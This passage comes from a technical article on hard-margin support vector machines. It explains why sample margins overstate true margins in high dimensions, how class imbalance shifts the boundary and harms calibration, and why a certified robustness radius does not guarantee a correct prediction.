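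If the labels carry a signal, a sample can remain separable beyond n = 2d. Below n = 2d, the margin comes mostly from noise. Solving the corollary's equations for β = 8, where the best possible classifier has an error rate of about 7%, gives the following values.

| d/n | Margin, random labels | Margin, β = 8 | Error rate on new points, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 42% |
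| 50 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 47% |

A strong signal widens the margin by 3% at d/n = 10. Removing training points also widens the margin, but it raises the error rate because the SVM has less information about θ and orients its boundary less accurately. As the number of samples per dimension approaches zero, the margin approaches √(d/n) and the error rate approaches 50%.

Montanari and colleagues checked the corollary in simulations with 800 dimensions, for β = 1, 2 and 8. They varied n and averaged over 20 data sets at each setting, and the results agreed closely with the predicted margins and error rates. They call the joint rise in margin and error "somewhat counterintuitive", because classical theory associates wide margins with low error. They explain that the sample margin is not close to its population value in this regime.

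They also compared the actual error rate with a classical margin bound. Its main term is 4√(d/n)/κ, the same as in the theorem from Worrell's lecture when the points lie about √d from the origin. Since κ is always below √(d/n) in this model, the bound exceeds 1 at every sample size, even without the factor of 4. As samples become scarcer, the bound falls towards 4 while the error rate rises.

In a second model, the labels depend equally on 800 features, the sample has 400 points, and the classifier uses only the first p features. Once the data are separable, the error rate falls as p increases to 800, because each added feature carries information. Beyond 800, the added features are pure noise and the error rate rises. The margin grows in both ranges, so its growth alone does not indicate whether the classifier is improving.

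### Inputs that are not Gaussian

In later work, Montanari and colleagues remove the assumption of Gaussian inputs in two cases. In the first, the inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0. In the second, they are the outputs of a one-layer neural network with random weights and a smooth activation function. They compare each case with a Gaussian model that has the same covariances among the features and between features and labels. As n and d grow in proportion, the differences in margin and error rate between each case and its Gaussian model tend to 0.

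The proof is harder for the margin than for averages such as the mean training loss, because the margin depends on the single worst training point. A tiny change in the average loss could in principle accompany a large change in the margin. The solution is to write the fitted classifier as a weighted sum of its support vectors and prove that their number grows in proportion to n, so that no small group of unusual points controls the result.

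The matching Gaussian model keeps the covariances of the original data, so the table for independent coordinates of equal variance does not apply if the features are strongly correlated or a few of them vary much more than the rest.

### A handful of samples in very many dimensions

For studies with ten or twenty samples and thousands of dimensions, the natural approximation keeps the number of samples n fixed while the dimension d grows. In *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) found that in this limit the points tend to lie at nearly equal distances from one another, at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Almost all the remaining randomness is in the simplex's rotation.

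This geometry gives a formula for the margin. Suppose that each class has n/2 training points, that the class means are a distance M apart, and that every coordinate has standard deviation σ. Choose a weighted average of the training points in each class. Because the noise in different points is nearly orthogonal, the squared distance between the two averages is about

M² + σ²d · (sum of all squared weights).

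The weights in each class add up to 1, so the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal, and it is then 4/n. The closest points of the two hulls are thus approximately the two sample means, at a squared distance of M² + 4σ²d/n. The margin is half the distance, so

γ̂² ≈ (M/2)² + σ²d/n.

The second term comes entirely from noise. With d = 1,000, ten points per class and equal means, γ̂ ≈ σ√50, or about 7.1σ. If the means are 4σ apart, γ̂ rises only to about 7.3σ. The sample margin varies by about σ/√(2n) = 0.16σ from one sample to the next, so a single margin isn't enough to distinguish the two cases reliably.

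A classifier can be accurate even when noise widens its margin. In one simulation by Nakayama and colleagues, each class has ten points with σ = 1, and the means differ by 1/3 in every coordinate, so M² = d/9. The error rate falls towards 0 as the dimension grows, because each new coordinate adds information. But the formula gives γ̂² = d/36 + d/20, so when the dimension is high, the margin still overstates half the distance between the means by a factor of 1.67, even with almost no errors.

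### Data piling

When all the weights are positive, every training point is a support vector and lies at exactly the distance γ̂ from the boundary. Projected onto w, each class collapses to a single point, which statisticians call data piling. Carmichael and Marron explain that directions with complete piling exist whenever d ≥ n − 1 and the points are in general position. The maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two piles farthest apart. They prove that the hard-margin SVM always points in the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors. When every training point is a support vector, the SVM direction is therefore the maximal data piling direction of the whole sample.

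Piling also gives a more exact value for the noise margin. To collapse each class to a point, w must be perpendicular to all differences between points of the same class. These differences span n − 2 dimensions, so only noise in the other d − n + 2 dimensions can contribute to the gap. For equal means, the average squared margin is σ²(d − n + 2)/n. In the example with 20 points, this is 49.1σ² instead of 50σ², consistent with the factor √(d/n − 1) in the random-label formula.

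Having more dimensions than samples is not enough for complete piling, where every training point is a support vector. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that for independent features, d must grow faster than linearly in n. The table of random-label margins is consistent with this. At d/n = 10, 0.13% of training points are not support vectors, which is an average of 0.13 points in a sample of 100 but 13 in a sample of 10,000.

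When piling is complete, a plot of the training points along w shows two tight clusters far apart, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. But piling does not imply a high error rate. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, note that an SVM can predict well even when all its training points are support vectors. The older rule that few support vectors indicate good performance does not help here.

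### Bias correction moves the boundary

The "bias correction" in the title of the paper by Nakayama and colleagues addresses an error in the position of the boundary rather than the overstatement of margins.

The noise in a sample mean has a squared length of about T = σ²d/n₁ for a class with n₁ training points, so the smaller class's sample mean lies farther from its true mean. A new point's noise is almost orthogonal to the training data, so the point appears too far from the smaller class, and a boundary halfway between the sample means assigns too many new points to the larger class. A class with more variance loses points in the same way. If the T values of the two classes differ by more than M², the error rate for one class approaches 100% as d grows.

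The correction estimates T for each class from the scatter of its training points and subtracts a constant from w·x + b. This changes neither w nor the gap between the two piles. With 6 and 14 training points, σ = 1 and M² = d/9, the boundary moves towards the larger class by 27% of the sample margin. This leaves the nearest training points at 73% of their original distance from the boundary, but that distance isn't an estimate of the true margin. When the classes have equal size and variance, the correction is close to 0 even if the whole margin comes from noise.

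Subtracting both T values from the squared distance between the sample means could correct for the noise in the gap, because it gives an estimate of M² that is right on average. With ten points per class, 1,000 dimensions and class means 4σ apart, the estimate averages 16σ² with a standard deviation of about 10σ². It measures how far apart the class means are, but the true margin is still 0.

### A few dominant directions

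The simplex geometry holds only if no single direction accounts for a substantial share of the total variance. Gene expression data often fail this condition. Nakayama (2026), in *Asymptotic properties of support vector machines in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, analyses "spiked" data, where a few directions each keep a fixed share of the variance as d grows. In those directions the sample behaves like a small sample in few dimensions, so its arrangement remains random. With a fixed number of samples, the SVM's error rate then tends to neither 0 nor 1.

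The spike can raise the error rate even when it is at right angles to the difference between the means and so carries no information about the label. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions, one training point per class and M² equal to the total variance, the average error rate was 1% when the spike accounted for 10% of the variance and 25% when it accounted for 80%. Adding samples quickly reduces the error. In another simulation where the spike accounted for 80% of the variance, the error rates of the two classes added up to 27 percentage points with two training points per class and less than 0.1 with ten.

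The 2017 bias correction can increase errors on such data because it treats the spike's variance as ordinary noise. With 12 training points in one class, 6 in the other, and an 80% spike, the sum of the two classes' error rates was 3 percentage points for the plain SVM and 49 for the corrected one. A correction that leaves out the spike's variance reduced the sum to 2. Without a spike, the plain SVM misclassified one whole class, and the original correction eliminated the errors.

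A spike also changes the size of the noise margin. Suppose the classes are balanced and the spike is at right angles to the mean difference. Let V be the total variance, which is σ²d when all coordinates have the same variance, and let s be the spike's share of it. Equal weights on the training points give an average squared margin of at most (M/2)² + V/n. The SVM can use other weights to bring the two hulls closer together along the spike, but it can't remove the remaining noise, so the squared margin is at least about (M/2)² + (1 − s)V/n. With V = 1,000, n = 20, equal means and an 80% spike, the average squared margin is between 10 and 50. The margin is therefore roughly 3 to 7, compared with 7 without a spike.

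### Outliers

Outliers can also shrink a noise margin without making it more accurate. In *Outliers and the hard-margin linear SVM in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, Nakayama (2026) keeps n fixed, lets d grow and adds a few outliers to the training data. The outliers lie in directions nearly orthogonal to the mean difference and to one another. Their effect depends on their squared distance, including their own noise, from the midpoint between the class means. Together, m outliers at the same squared distance D have the effect of one outlier at squared distance D/m.

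In the simulations, each class has ten ordinary points in 20,000 dimensions, with σ = 1 and M² = 3,000. Without outliers, the margin is √(750 + 1,000), or about 42. Adding one outlier with D = 700 to the second class reduces the margin to about 29. The outlier is so close to the midpoint that it becomes the only support vector of its class. The nearest points of the two hulls are then the outlier and the first class's sample mean, which is at a squared distance of 2,750 from the midpoint. The directions from the midpoint to these two points are orthogonal, so the squared distance between the points is 2,750 + 700 = 3,450, and the margin is half the square root of that.

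The boundary shifts so far that it misclassifies nearly every new point of the first class, which has no outlier. Adding a matching outlier to that class moves the boundary back to the middle, and both error rates were 0 in the simulations. The fitted w now has components along both outliers, but new points have almost no extent in those directions, so the predictions again match those of the clean SVM. The formula for two matching outliers gives a margin of 17. The classifiers with margins of 17 and 42 make almost no errors, while the one with a margin of 29 misclassifies nearly all of one class.

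## How many new points fall inside the sample margin

An overstated margin does little harm to most users if new points rarely fall inside it. How often they do, on average, has a simple answer that requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. Here and below, "inside the margin" includes misclassified points, so the share of new points inside it is the robust loss at radius γ̂.

### The exchange argument

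Suppose we fit a hard-margin SVM to n points and then draw one more point from the same population. The old solution remains optimal with the new point included only if it satisfies that point's constraint, so the new point falls inside the margin exactly when adding it to the training data would change the solution.

Now consider all n + 1 points together. They are independent draws from one population, so each of them is equally likely to have come last. The probability that the last point changes the solution is then the average, over all n + 1 points, of the probability that a given point does. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* writes out this step for misclassified points. Zhao (2012), in *Lecture Notes 15*, uses the term "essential support vectors" for the points whose removal would lead to a different SVM. If K is their number among the n + 1 points, then

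expected share of new points inside the margin = E[K]/(n + 1).

A support vector need not be essential. For example, the positive points (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the negative points (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) all lie on the edges of the margin, but removing any one of them leaves the boundary at x₁ = 0, so K = 0. Such cases require specially placed points, which occur with probability 0 when the data have a continuous density.

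K is at most d + 1 when the n + 1 points are separable. The support vectors of each class lie in a plane perpendicular to w, so points on the same edge can differ in only d − 1 directions. Once the differences within the two classes span those directions, any further support vector is redundant. If the classes have k₁ and k₂ essential points, then (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) is at most d − 1, so k₁ + k₂ is at most d + 1. On average, therefore, at most a fraction (d + 1)/(n + 1) of new points falls inside the margin.

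If the classes overlap, adding one more point can make n separable points non-separable. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that every non-separable set of points contains a non-separable subset of at most d + 2 points. Removing a point can restore separability only if the point belongs to that subset. The probability that n points are separable and the next one falls inside their margin is therefore at most (d + 2)/(n + 1) for any population.

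Bousquet and colleagues trace this argument to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who used it to bound the error rate. For errors it gives only an inequality, because a new point can change the solution without being misclassified. Kowalczyk's *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator* shows that the inequality becomes an equality when points inside the margin are counted along with errors. The proof covers soft-margin SVMs with a smooth penalty and no more samples than dimensions, and Kowalczyk states that it extends to the hard margin with minor changes. In the soft-margin case, the share of training points inside the margin equals, on average, the share of new points that fall there. A hard-margin fit has no training points inside the margin, so the number of support vectors on its edges, divided by n, is used instead to estimate the share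 of new points that will fall inside.

These are averages over samples, so a single sample can exceed the bound. In the four-point example with the rectangles, 89% of new points fall inside the margin of 2.5, while the bound for n = 4 and d = 2 is 3/5. Bousquet and colleagues also prove a bound on the error rate that holds with high probability for a single sample.

### A wide overstatement with few points inside

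For the uniform classes on a line, with m training points per class, the positive edge of the margin is the smallest positive training point. A new positive point falls inside the margin if it is smaller than all m of them. This has probability 1/(m + 1), since each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the smallest. The same holds for the negative class. The share of new points inside the margin is 17% for five training points per class, 2% for 50 and 0.2% for 500. For γ = 0.1, the sample margin exceeds the true one by 150%, 18% and 1.8% at these sample sizes.

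The share stays at 1/(m + 1) for any continuous distribution on the line, because it depends only on the order of the points. The excess γ̂ − γ depends on how thinly the points are spread near the facing edges. The two can differ greatly in higher dimensions. For the two ten-dimensional balls with a true margin of 1, an SVM trained on about 10,000 points per class overstates the margin by at least 13% on average, yet at most 0.06% of new points fall inside it. In that case, the overstatement matters little to a user who can accept rare failures.

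Some populations come close to the bound. *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Long and Long, 2020) proves that no method of choosing a linear boundary can guarantee an expected error rate below about d/n. On the populations hardest for the SVM, nearly all the new points inside the margin must therefore be misclassified. More ordinary populations can also come close. For Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a linear rule without noise, solving the equations of Montanari and colleagues for n much larger than d gives a share of about d/n inside the margin. The SVM misclassifies about half of those points.

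The bound is vacuous once d reaches n, but the identity behind it still holds. When data piling is complete, every training point is an essential support vector, so by the identity every new point falls inside the margin. The classifier can still be accurate, as Hsu and colleagues note. Nakayama and colleagues simulate ten points per class, with class means that differ by 1/3 in every coordinate. For this setup, the margin formula implies that new points lie on the correct side of the boundary, but at a distance of only about 36% of the sample margin. In 20,000 dimensions, the sample margin is about 39 and new points lie about 14 from the boundary, give or take 1. The error rate and the coverage at radius γ̂ are therefore both practically zero.

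### Two Gaussian classes

Between these extremes, the share inside the margin depends on how well the SVM finds the right direction. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, derive the full distribution of signed distances for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. Every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the means in those units. The number of samples n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio, and the data are separable. If both classes are equally common, the signed distances approach

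ρ‖μ‖ + G for new points and max{κ, ρ‖μ‖ + G} for training points.

Here κ is the limit of the sample margin, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the fitted w and μ, and G is a standard normal random variable.

The first formula holds because w does not depend on the new point. A new point's distance from the boundary is its class mean's distance, ρ‖μ‖, plus its own noise along w. The second formula describes the same bell curve, but with all the mass below κ moved to κ, the edge of the margin. Fitting raises the training points that would have fallen below κ to κ and leaves the others where they were.

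How far the SVM can raise them depends on the number of dimensions. The part of w at right angles to μ has length √(1 − ρ²), and the SVM uses this part to fit the noise of individual training points. As with random labels, the squared shortfalls have to match what the dimensions can make up:

E[(κ − ρ‖μ‖ − G)₊²] = (1 − ρ²)·d/n.

As in the model of Montanari and colleagues, the SVM settles on the angle that gives the largest κ. Setting the derivative to zero gives a second equation,

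ρ = (n/d)·‖μ‖·E[(κ − ρ‖μ‖ − G)₊],

and the two together determine κ and ρ. They also give the share of new points inside the margin as (d/n)·(1 − ρκ/‖μ‖), which is below d/n for any positive κ. It equals the share of training points on the edge of the margin, as the exchange identity requires.

For ‖μ‖ = 2, the class means are four standard deviations apart, as in the planar example of Carmichael and Marron. The best possible boundary misclassifies 2.3% of new points and has a radius of 0.72 at 90% coverage. Solving the equations for the SVM gives the following values.

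| n/d | Sample margin | Average signed distance of new points | New points inside the margin | Misclassified | Radius at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.55 | 1.01 | 99% | 15.5% | none |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 69% | 8.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 48% | 7.0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 30% | 6.2% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 15% | 5.5% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.63 | 9% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
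| 20 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.38 |

With 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions, every training point is at least 3.55 from the boundary, but the average new point is 1.01 from it. The classifier labels 84% of new points correctly even though they lie closer to the boundary than the sample margin. As samples are added, the margin shrinks and the radius that covers 90% of new points grows, so choosing the fit with the largest sample margin would mean choosing the worst one.

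The sample margin stays positive up to about n = 20.7d, ten times Cover's threshold for random labels, although the true margin is 0 throughout. At about n = 20.7d the sample margin reaches 0, so a new point is inside the margin only if the SVM misclassifies it. The share of new points inside the margin and the error rate are then both d/n, or 4.8%.

A wide margin still limits the number of errors. For boundaries through the origin, Zhao proves that leaving out each of n + 1 points in turn produces at most D²/γ̂² errors, where D is the largest distance of any point from the origin and γ̂ is the margin of all n + 1 points. In the Gaussian model D² is close to d, so the bound on the error rate is about 79% for n/d = 0.1, 50% for n/d = 1, and over 100% for n/d = 10. The actual error rates are 15.5%, 7.0% and 5.1%, so the bound is loose in the first two cases and vacuous in the third, where the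 classifier is most accurate.

Beyond the threshold no hard-margin solution exists, so Lyu and colleagues use logistic regression, which fits a linear boundary by penalising each training point according to its signed distance from the boundary. Training points then lie farther on their correct sides than new points do, but the fit shifts them smoothly, without a sharp cut-off. The difference between training and new points shrinks as n/d increases.

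### Simulated and real data

Lyu and colleagues tested the cut-off bell curve on a simulated sample of 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 1.75 and 15% of the points in the smaller class. In each class, the signed distances of test points followed a normal curve, and those of training points followed the same curve cut off at the margin.

They then looked for the same pattern in three real data sets, each with one class much rarer than the other.

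| Data | Classes (smaller class first) | n | d | Smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single blood cells | memory and naive CD4 T cells | 953 | 2,000 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, features from ResNet-18 | deer and dogs | 555 | 512 | 10% |
| IMDb film reviews, features from BERT | negative and positive | 6,377 | 768 | 2% |

ResNet-18 is an image-recognition network and BERT is a language model. The researchers kept both pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on each network's output. They took the training and test points from data the network had not been trained on, because reused data could by itself have produced a gap between training and test points. The plots show logistic regression fits. On separable data, the fit's direction approaches that of the hard-margin SVM as training continues or as the penalty on ‖w‖ shrinks to zero, so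 the theory should apply to it.

In all three cases, two cut-off normal curves fitted the training distances, and the cut-off removed more of the smaller class's curve. The same researchers, Lyu and colleagues, later found this pattern again when they trained a linear classifier to tell truthful answers from false ones, using the internal activations of the large language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

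The theorem assumes that features are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions. Real features meet neither condition, so this agreement is encouraging. The agreement is in the shape of the distributions, though, and the table's values for ‖μ‖ = 2 do not carry over to real features. Lyu and colleagues offer a conjecture about the signed distances for classes that vary more in some directions than in others, with the number of high-variance directions growing in proportion to d. They offer another for three or more classes, and their plots of simulated data and CIFAR-10 features for that case show a bell-shaped cloud cut off along several planes.

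The exchange bound applies to an SVM on any of these data sets, but it gives no useful limit for the blood cells, where d exceeds n. It allows up to 92% of new photographs and 12% of new film reviews to fall inside the margin. But only 2% of the reviews are negative, so the bound would hold even if every new negative review fell inside the margin.

### The smaller class loses more

When the classes are unequal in size, the limiting boundary shifts from the midpoint between the means towards the smaller class by some amount s. New points of the smaller class then have an average signed distance of ρ‖μ‖ − s, and those of the larger class have ρ‖μ‖ + s, although the sample margin is the same on both sides.

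The shift occurs because moving the boundary slightly towards one class increases that class's shortfalls and reduces the other's. At the best position these effects cancel, so the two classes have equal total shortfalls. If the smaller class contains 15% of the points, its average shortfall must be 0.85/0.15 = 5.7 times that of the larger class. The SVM can place its boundary close to the smaller class because it only needs to raise a few training points there, but fitting does not raise new points.

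Solving the equations for the simulation with 10,000 points gives a sample margin of 0.94 and a shift of 0.60. In the smaller class, 61% of new points fall inside the margin and the SVM misclassifies 25%. In the larger class, 18% fall inside the margin and the SVM misclassifies 3%. Over the whole population, 24% of new points fall inside the margin. An average over both classes can therefore hide a much worse result for the smaller class, which in medical data may be the patients who have the disease.

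A common remedy is to require a larger margin for the smaller class, τ times that of the larger one. Lyu and colleagues prove that this moves the boundary within the gap between the classes without changing the direction of w or the width of the gap. In their simulations with 100 samples in 200 dimensions, the standard SVM misclassified nearly all of the smaller class when it was very rare, while the best τ kept the two error rates equal.

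For the example above, the best value is τ = 4.4, which makes the error rate 10% in both classes. The total error rate rises from 6.4% to 10% because most points belong to the larger class, so rebalancing makes sense only if errors on the smaller class matter more. The nearest training points are now 1.54 from the boundary in the smaller class and 0.35 in the larger. The same shares of new points as before, 61% and 18%, fall short of these distances, because only the boundary moved. Rebalancing therefore corrects the boundary's position, as the bias correction of Nakayama and colleagues does, but does not reduce the overstated gap.

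Lyu and colleagues also study how rare the smaller class can become before rebalancing fails. They let the dimension, the distance between the means and the rarity of the smaller class all grow together. Let n₊ be the number of training points in the smaller class. Their conditions amount to a comparison of d/n₊, which is the squared length of the noise in that class's sample mean, with powers of ‖μ‖:

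- If d/n₊ is much smaller than ‖μ‖², the standard SVM classifies both classes almost perfectly.
- If d/n₊ lies well between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴, the standard SVM misclassifies almost the whole smaller class, but an SVM with a suitable τ makes almost no errors on either class.
- If d/n₊ is much larger than ‖μ‖⁴, the average of the two error rates is close to 50% for every τ.

These are order-of-magnitude statements and do not give exact sample sizes. They do show that the number of samples in the smaller class matters more than the total, since adding points to the larger class alone does not reduce d/n₊.

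### Confidence estimates

Many classifiers report a probability with each prediction. A common way to get one from a linear boundary is to convert the signed value f = w·x + b into 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the estimated probability that the point is positive. Lyu and colleagues study this conversion with ‖w‖ = 1, so that f is the signed distance from the boundary. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the points to which it assigns a probability of 80% are positive.

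These probabilities are much higher for training points than for new points. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 2 and n/d = 0.1, every training point is at least 3.55 from the boundary, so its estimated probability of belonging to its own class is at least 97%. Fewer than 1% of new points reach 97%, and 15.5% are on the wrong side of the boundary. The problem is worse for logistic regression without a penalty on ‖w‖. On separable data, ‖w‖ grows without limit during training, which pushes nearly all probabilities towards 0% or 100%, including those of misclassified points.

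The conversion can also give new points too little confidence. With balanced classes, the correct probability for a new point at distance f is 1/(1 + e^(−2ρ‖μ‖f)). For ‖μ‖ = 2 and n/d = 1, a point at distance 1 on the positive side gets an estimate of 73%, but the correct value is 95%. The conversion is accurate only if 2ρ‖μ‖ is close to 1.

That is nearly the case in a simulation by Lyu and colleagues with 1,000 samples, 500 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 1, where 2ρ‖μ‖ is about 1.2 for balanced classes. They chose the best τ in each case and measured the calibration error (the average squared difference between the estimated and correct probabilities). As the smaller class shrank from 50% of the data to 25%, 10% and 5%, the calibration error rose from 0.001 to 0.04, 0.12 and 0.18.

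Much of this comes from the rebalancing, although Lyu and colleagues present it as an effect of imbalance on overfitted classifiers. With the best τ, the boundary lies halfway between the means however rare the smaller class is. A new point on the boundary gets a 50% probability of belonging to the smaller class, but if that class makes up 5% of the population, the correct probability is 5%. More training data would not remove this difference, but adding the logarithm of the ratio of class frequencies to f would. Multiplying f by 2ρ‖μ‖ first would also correct the scale. The class frequencies are easy to estimate from a random sample, but estimating ρ‖μ‖ requires points not used in the fit, because the training distances are cut off at κ.

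## What a certified radius does and does not guarantee

A linear classifier's certified radius is exact no matter how few samples it was trained on, because the radius is the distance from the input to the fitted boundary. Unlike the calibration of a probability estimate, that distance does not depend on the population.

### The exact certificate

A shift δ of the input changes w·x + b by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ. The sign of w·x + b, and with it the prediction, therefore stays the same for every shift shorter than

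|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

No larger radius would be valid, because a shift δ along w towards the boundary changes w·x + b by ‖w‖‖δ‖ and flips the prediction whenever it is longer than the radius.

Euclidean length is only one way to measure a shift. If each coordinate may change by up to ε, the most damaging shift moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. This changes w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. If the limit applies instead to the sum of the absolute changes, the most damaging shift changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and its absolute weight becomes the denominator. Mathematicians call these denominators dual norms. For the line fitted to four points from the two rectangles, w = (0.32, 0.24), and w·x + b equals 1 at the training point (2, 3). The radius there is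 2.5 in Euclidean distance, 1.8 for a limit on each coordinate and 3.1 for a limit on the sum.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove the Euclidean and per-coordinate versions for linear classifiers that first project the input onto fewer dimensions. The formula uses the weights on the original coordinates, obtained by combining the projection with the classifier. Likewise, for an SVM fitted to standardised features, each weight must be divided by its feature's standard deviation before the formula gives a radius in the original units. With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of the others, and the certified radius is the distance to the nearest boundary.

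In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review neural networks whose scores can change by at most a known amount per unit of shift in the input. Dividing the winning score's lead by that maximum rate, with a constant that depends on the distance measure, gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. This radius is smaller than the true distance to the boundary when the scores change more slowly than the maximum rate. A linear classifier's score changes at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, so its radius is exact. They also point out that a certifiable classifier isn't necessarily robust, because even exact certificates may be tiny.

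The number of samples n doesn't appear in the formula. Once training has set w and b, the radius follows from geometry, even if the training set had only four points or the labels were random. In *Kernel of Partition Paths*, Mahler (2026) also separates the radius from the error rate, for classifiers built from decision trees. The robust radius is deterministic once the model is fixed, but the bounds on the error rate hold only under explicit conditions on how the training data were used. If the same labels were used to build the features and to fit the final model, the standard bounds do not cover the whole procedure.

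### Four stronger claims

The certificate does not by itself show that the prediction is right, that the true label is constant within the radius, that new inputs will have a radius this large, or that the classes are this far apart. These stronger claims are easily confused with it, but each requires a premise that the formula does not supply.

The prediction is right throughout the certified radius only if it is right at the input, and the certificate does not establish this because its formula does not use the label. In the four-point example, the corner (−1, 3) belongs to the negative class but lies 0.1 on the positive side of the fitted line. Its certificate is valid, since no shift shorter than 0.1 changes the wrong prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input and so is certifiable everywhere, but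 has low accuracy.

An overstated margin makes wrong predictions look less likely than they are. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions, every training point is on its correct side and at least 3.55 from the boundary, but 2.2% of new points are misclassified with a certified radius of at least 1. A larger radius is still some evidence of a correct prediction here, because a new point at distance 1 has an 88% chance of being on its correct side.

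That evidence no longer holds if someone has already moved the input. The average new point in this example lies 1.01 from the boundary on the correct side. Moving it 4.56 straight across the boundary leaves it 3.55 away on the wrong side, where its certificate is as large as the sample margin. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot be used to distinguish a clean input from an attacked one, and add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees only the radii of a linear classifier can work out its boundary from d + 1 suitable inputs on one side of it, because the radius there is a linear function of the input.

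No property of the classifier can establish that the true label is constant within the certified radius, because that depends on what the labels mean. An overstated margin can make the radius extend past the point where the true label changes. In the four-point example, the training point (2, 3) has a certified radius of 2.5, but the best boundary, x₁ = 0, is only 2 away.

New inputs generally lie closer to the fitted boundary than the training points do, so their certified radii are generally smaller. A user can still compute the exact radius of each new input when it arrives, but the sample margin doesn't guarantee how large that radius will be.

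The sample margin measures the separation between the classes only if the sample's hulls are as close together as the population's, but with few samples they are usually farther apart.

### A worked example

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study a population simple enough to test all four claims by calculation. Positive and negative labels are equally likely. The first coordinate is 6 for positive points and −6 for negative ones. In one of their experiments, the other 999 coordinates are independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the training set has 50 points.

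The true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The boundary x₁ = 0 makes no errors, and every possible point lies exactly 6 from it. Any tilted boundary misclassifies some possible points, because the noise is unbounded. The true margin is therefore 6.

Now fit a hard-margin SVM with a boundary through the origin. Write its direction as a vector of length 1, with a weight a on the first coordinate and a weight √(1 − a²) on some direction v among the noise coordinates. If zᵢ is the noise part of training point i, the point's signed distance from the boundary is

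6a + √(1 − a²) · yᵢ(v·zᵢ).

Whatever the value of a, the best v is the one that makes the smallest yᵢ(v·zᵢ) as large as possible. That is the hard-margin solution for the noise coordinates alone, and its margin γ̃ is a pure noise margin of the kind that random labels produce. The smallest signed distance is then 6a + √(1 − a²)·γ̃. It is largest when a = 6/√(36 + γ̃²), which gives

γ̂ = √(6² + γ̃²).

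Data piling again determines the size of γ̃. After each point is multiplied by its label, v must be perpendicular to the 49 independent differences between the resulting points, which leaves 950 of the 999 noise dimensions. The squared noise margin therefore averages 950/50 = 19, so γ̃ is about 4.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between samples. Clarysse and colleagues prove a looser bound, with γ̃ between 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability.

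The sample margin is thus √55, or about 7.4, which is 24% above the true margin. The fitted direction has a weight of 0.81 on the first coordinate and 0.59 on the noise. For a new point, the noise part is independent of v, so v·z is a standard normal number G. The signed distance of a new point is

0.81 · 6 + 0.59 · G ≈ 4.9 + 0.59 · G.

| Radius | Training points at least this far from the fitted boundary | New points at least this far from the fitted boundary | New points at least this far from x₁ = 0 |
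|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 4.9 | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |
| 7.4 | 100% | 0.0007% | 0% |

The classifier's error rate is below 1 in 10¹⁶, so mistaking the certificate for a guarantee of a correct prediction would do no practical harm on unshifted inputs. But about 97% of new points fall short of the radius of 6 that the best boundary gives to every point, and only about seven in a million reach the sample margin. The largest radius that holds for 99% of new points is about 3.5, less than half of what one would infer from the training points.

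The training points also show how the true label can change inside a certified ball. Lowering a positive training point's first coordinate by 6, with the noise unchanged, moves the point to the true boundary, but it is still 2.6 from the fitted boundary, on the positive side. After a shift of 7.4, its first coordinate is −1.4 and the classifier still predicts +1. The prediction changes only after a shift of about 9.2. The certificate correctly guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but that prediction is wrong in the part beyond the true boundary.

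The wrong labels matter if someone chooses the shift deliberately, or if a natural disturbance acts mainly on the coordinate that carries the signal. A random shift has almost no chance of reaching the wrong side, because its length is spread over 1,000 coordinates. A random shift of length 7.4 typically changes the first coordinate by about 0.2. The population produces no points with a first coordinate between −6 and 6, and the sign rule is one way to assign labels there.

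The classifier changes its prediction too late around the training points, but too early around most new points. The average new point needs a shift of only 4.9 to cross the fitted boundary. Part of that shift is along the noise direction v, so the first coordinate falls only from 6 to 2.1, and the true label is still positive when the prediction changes.

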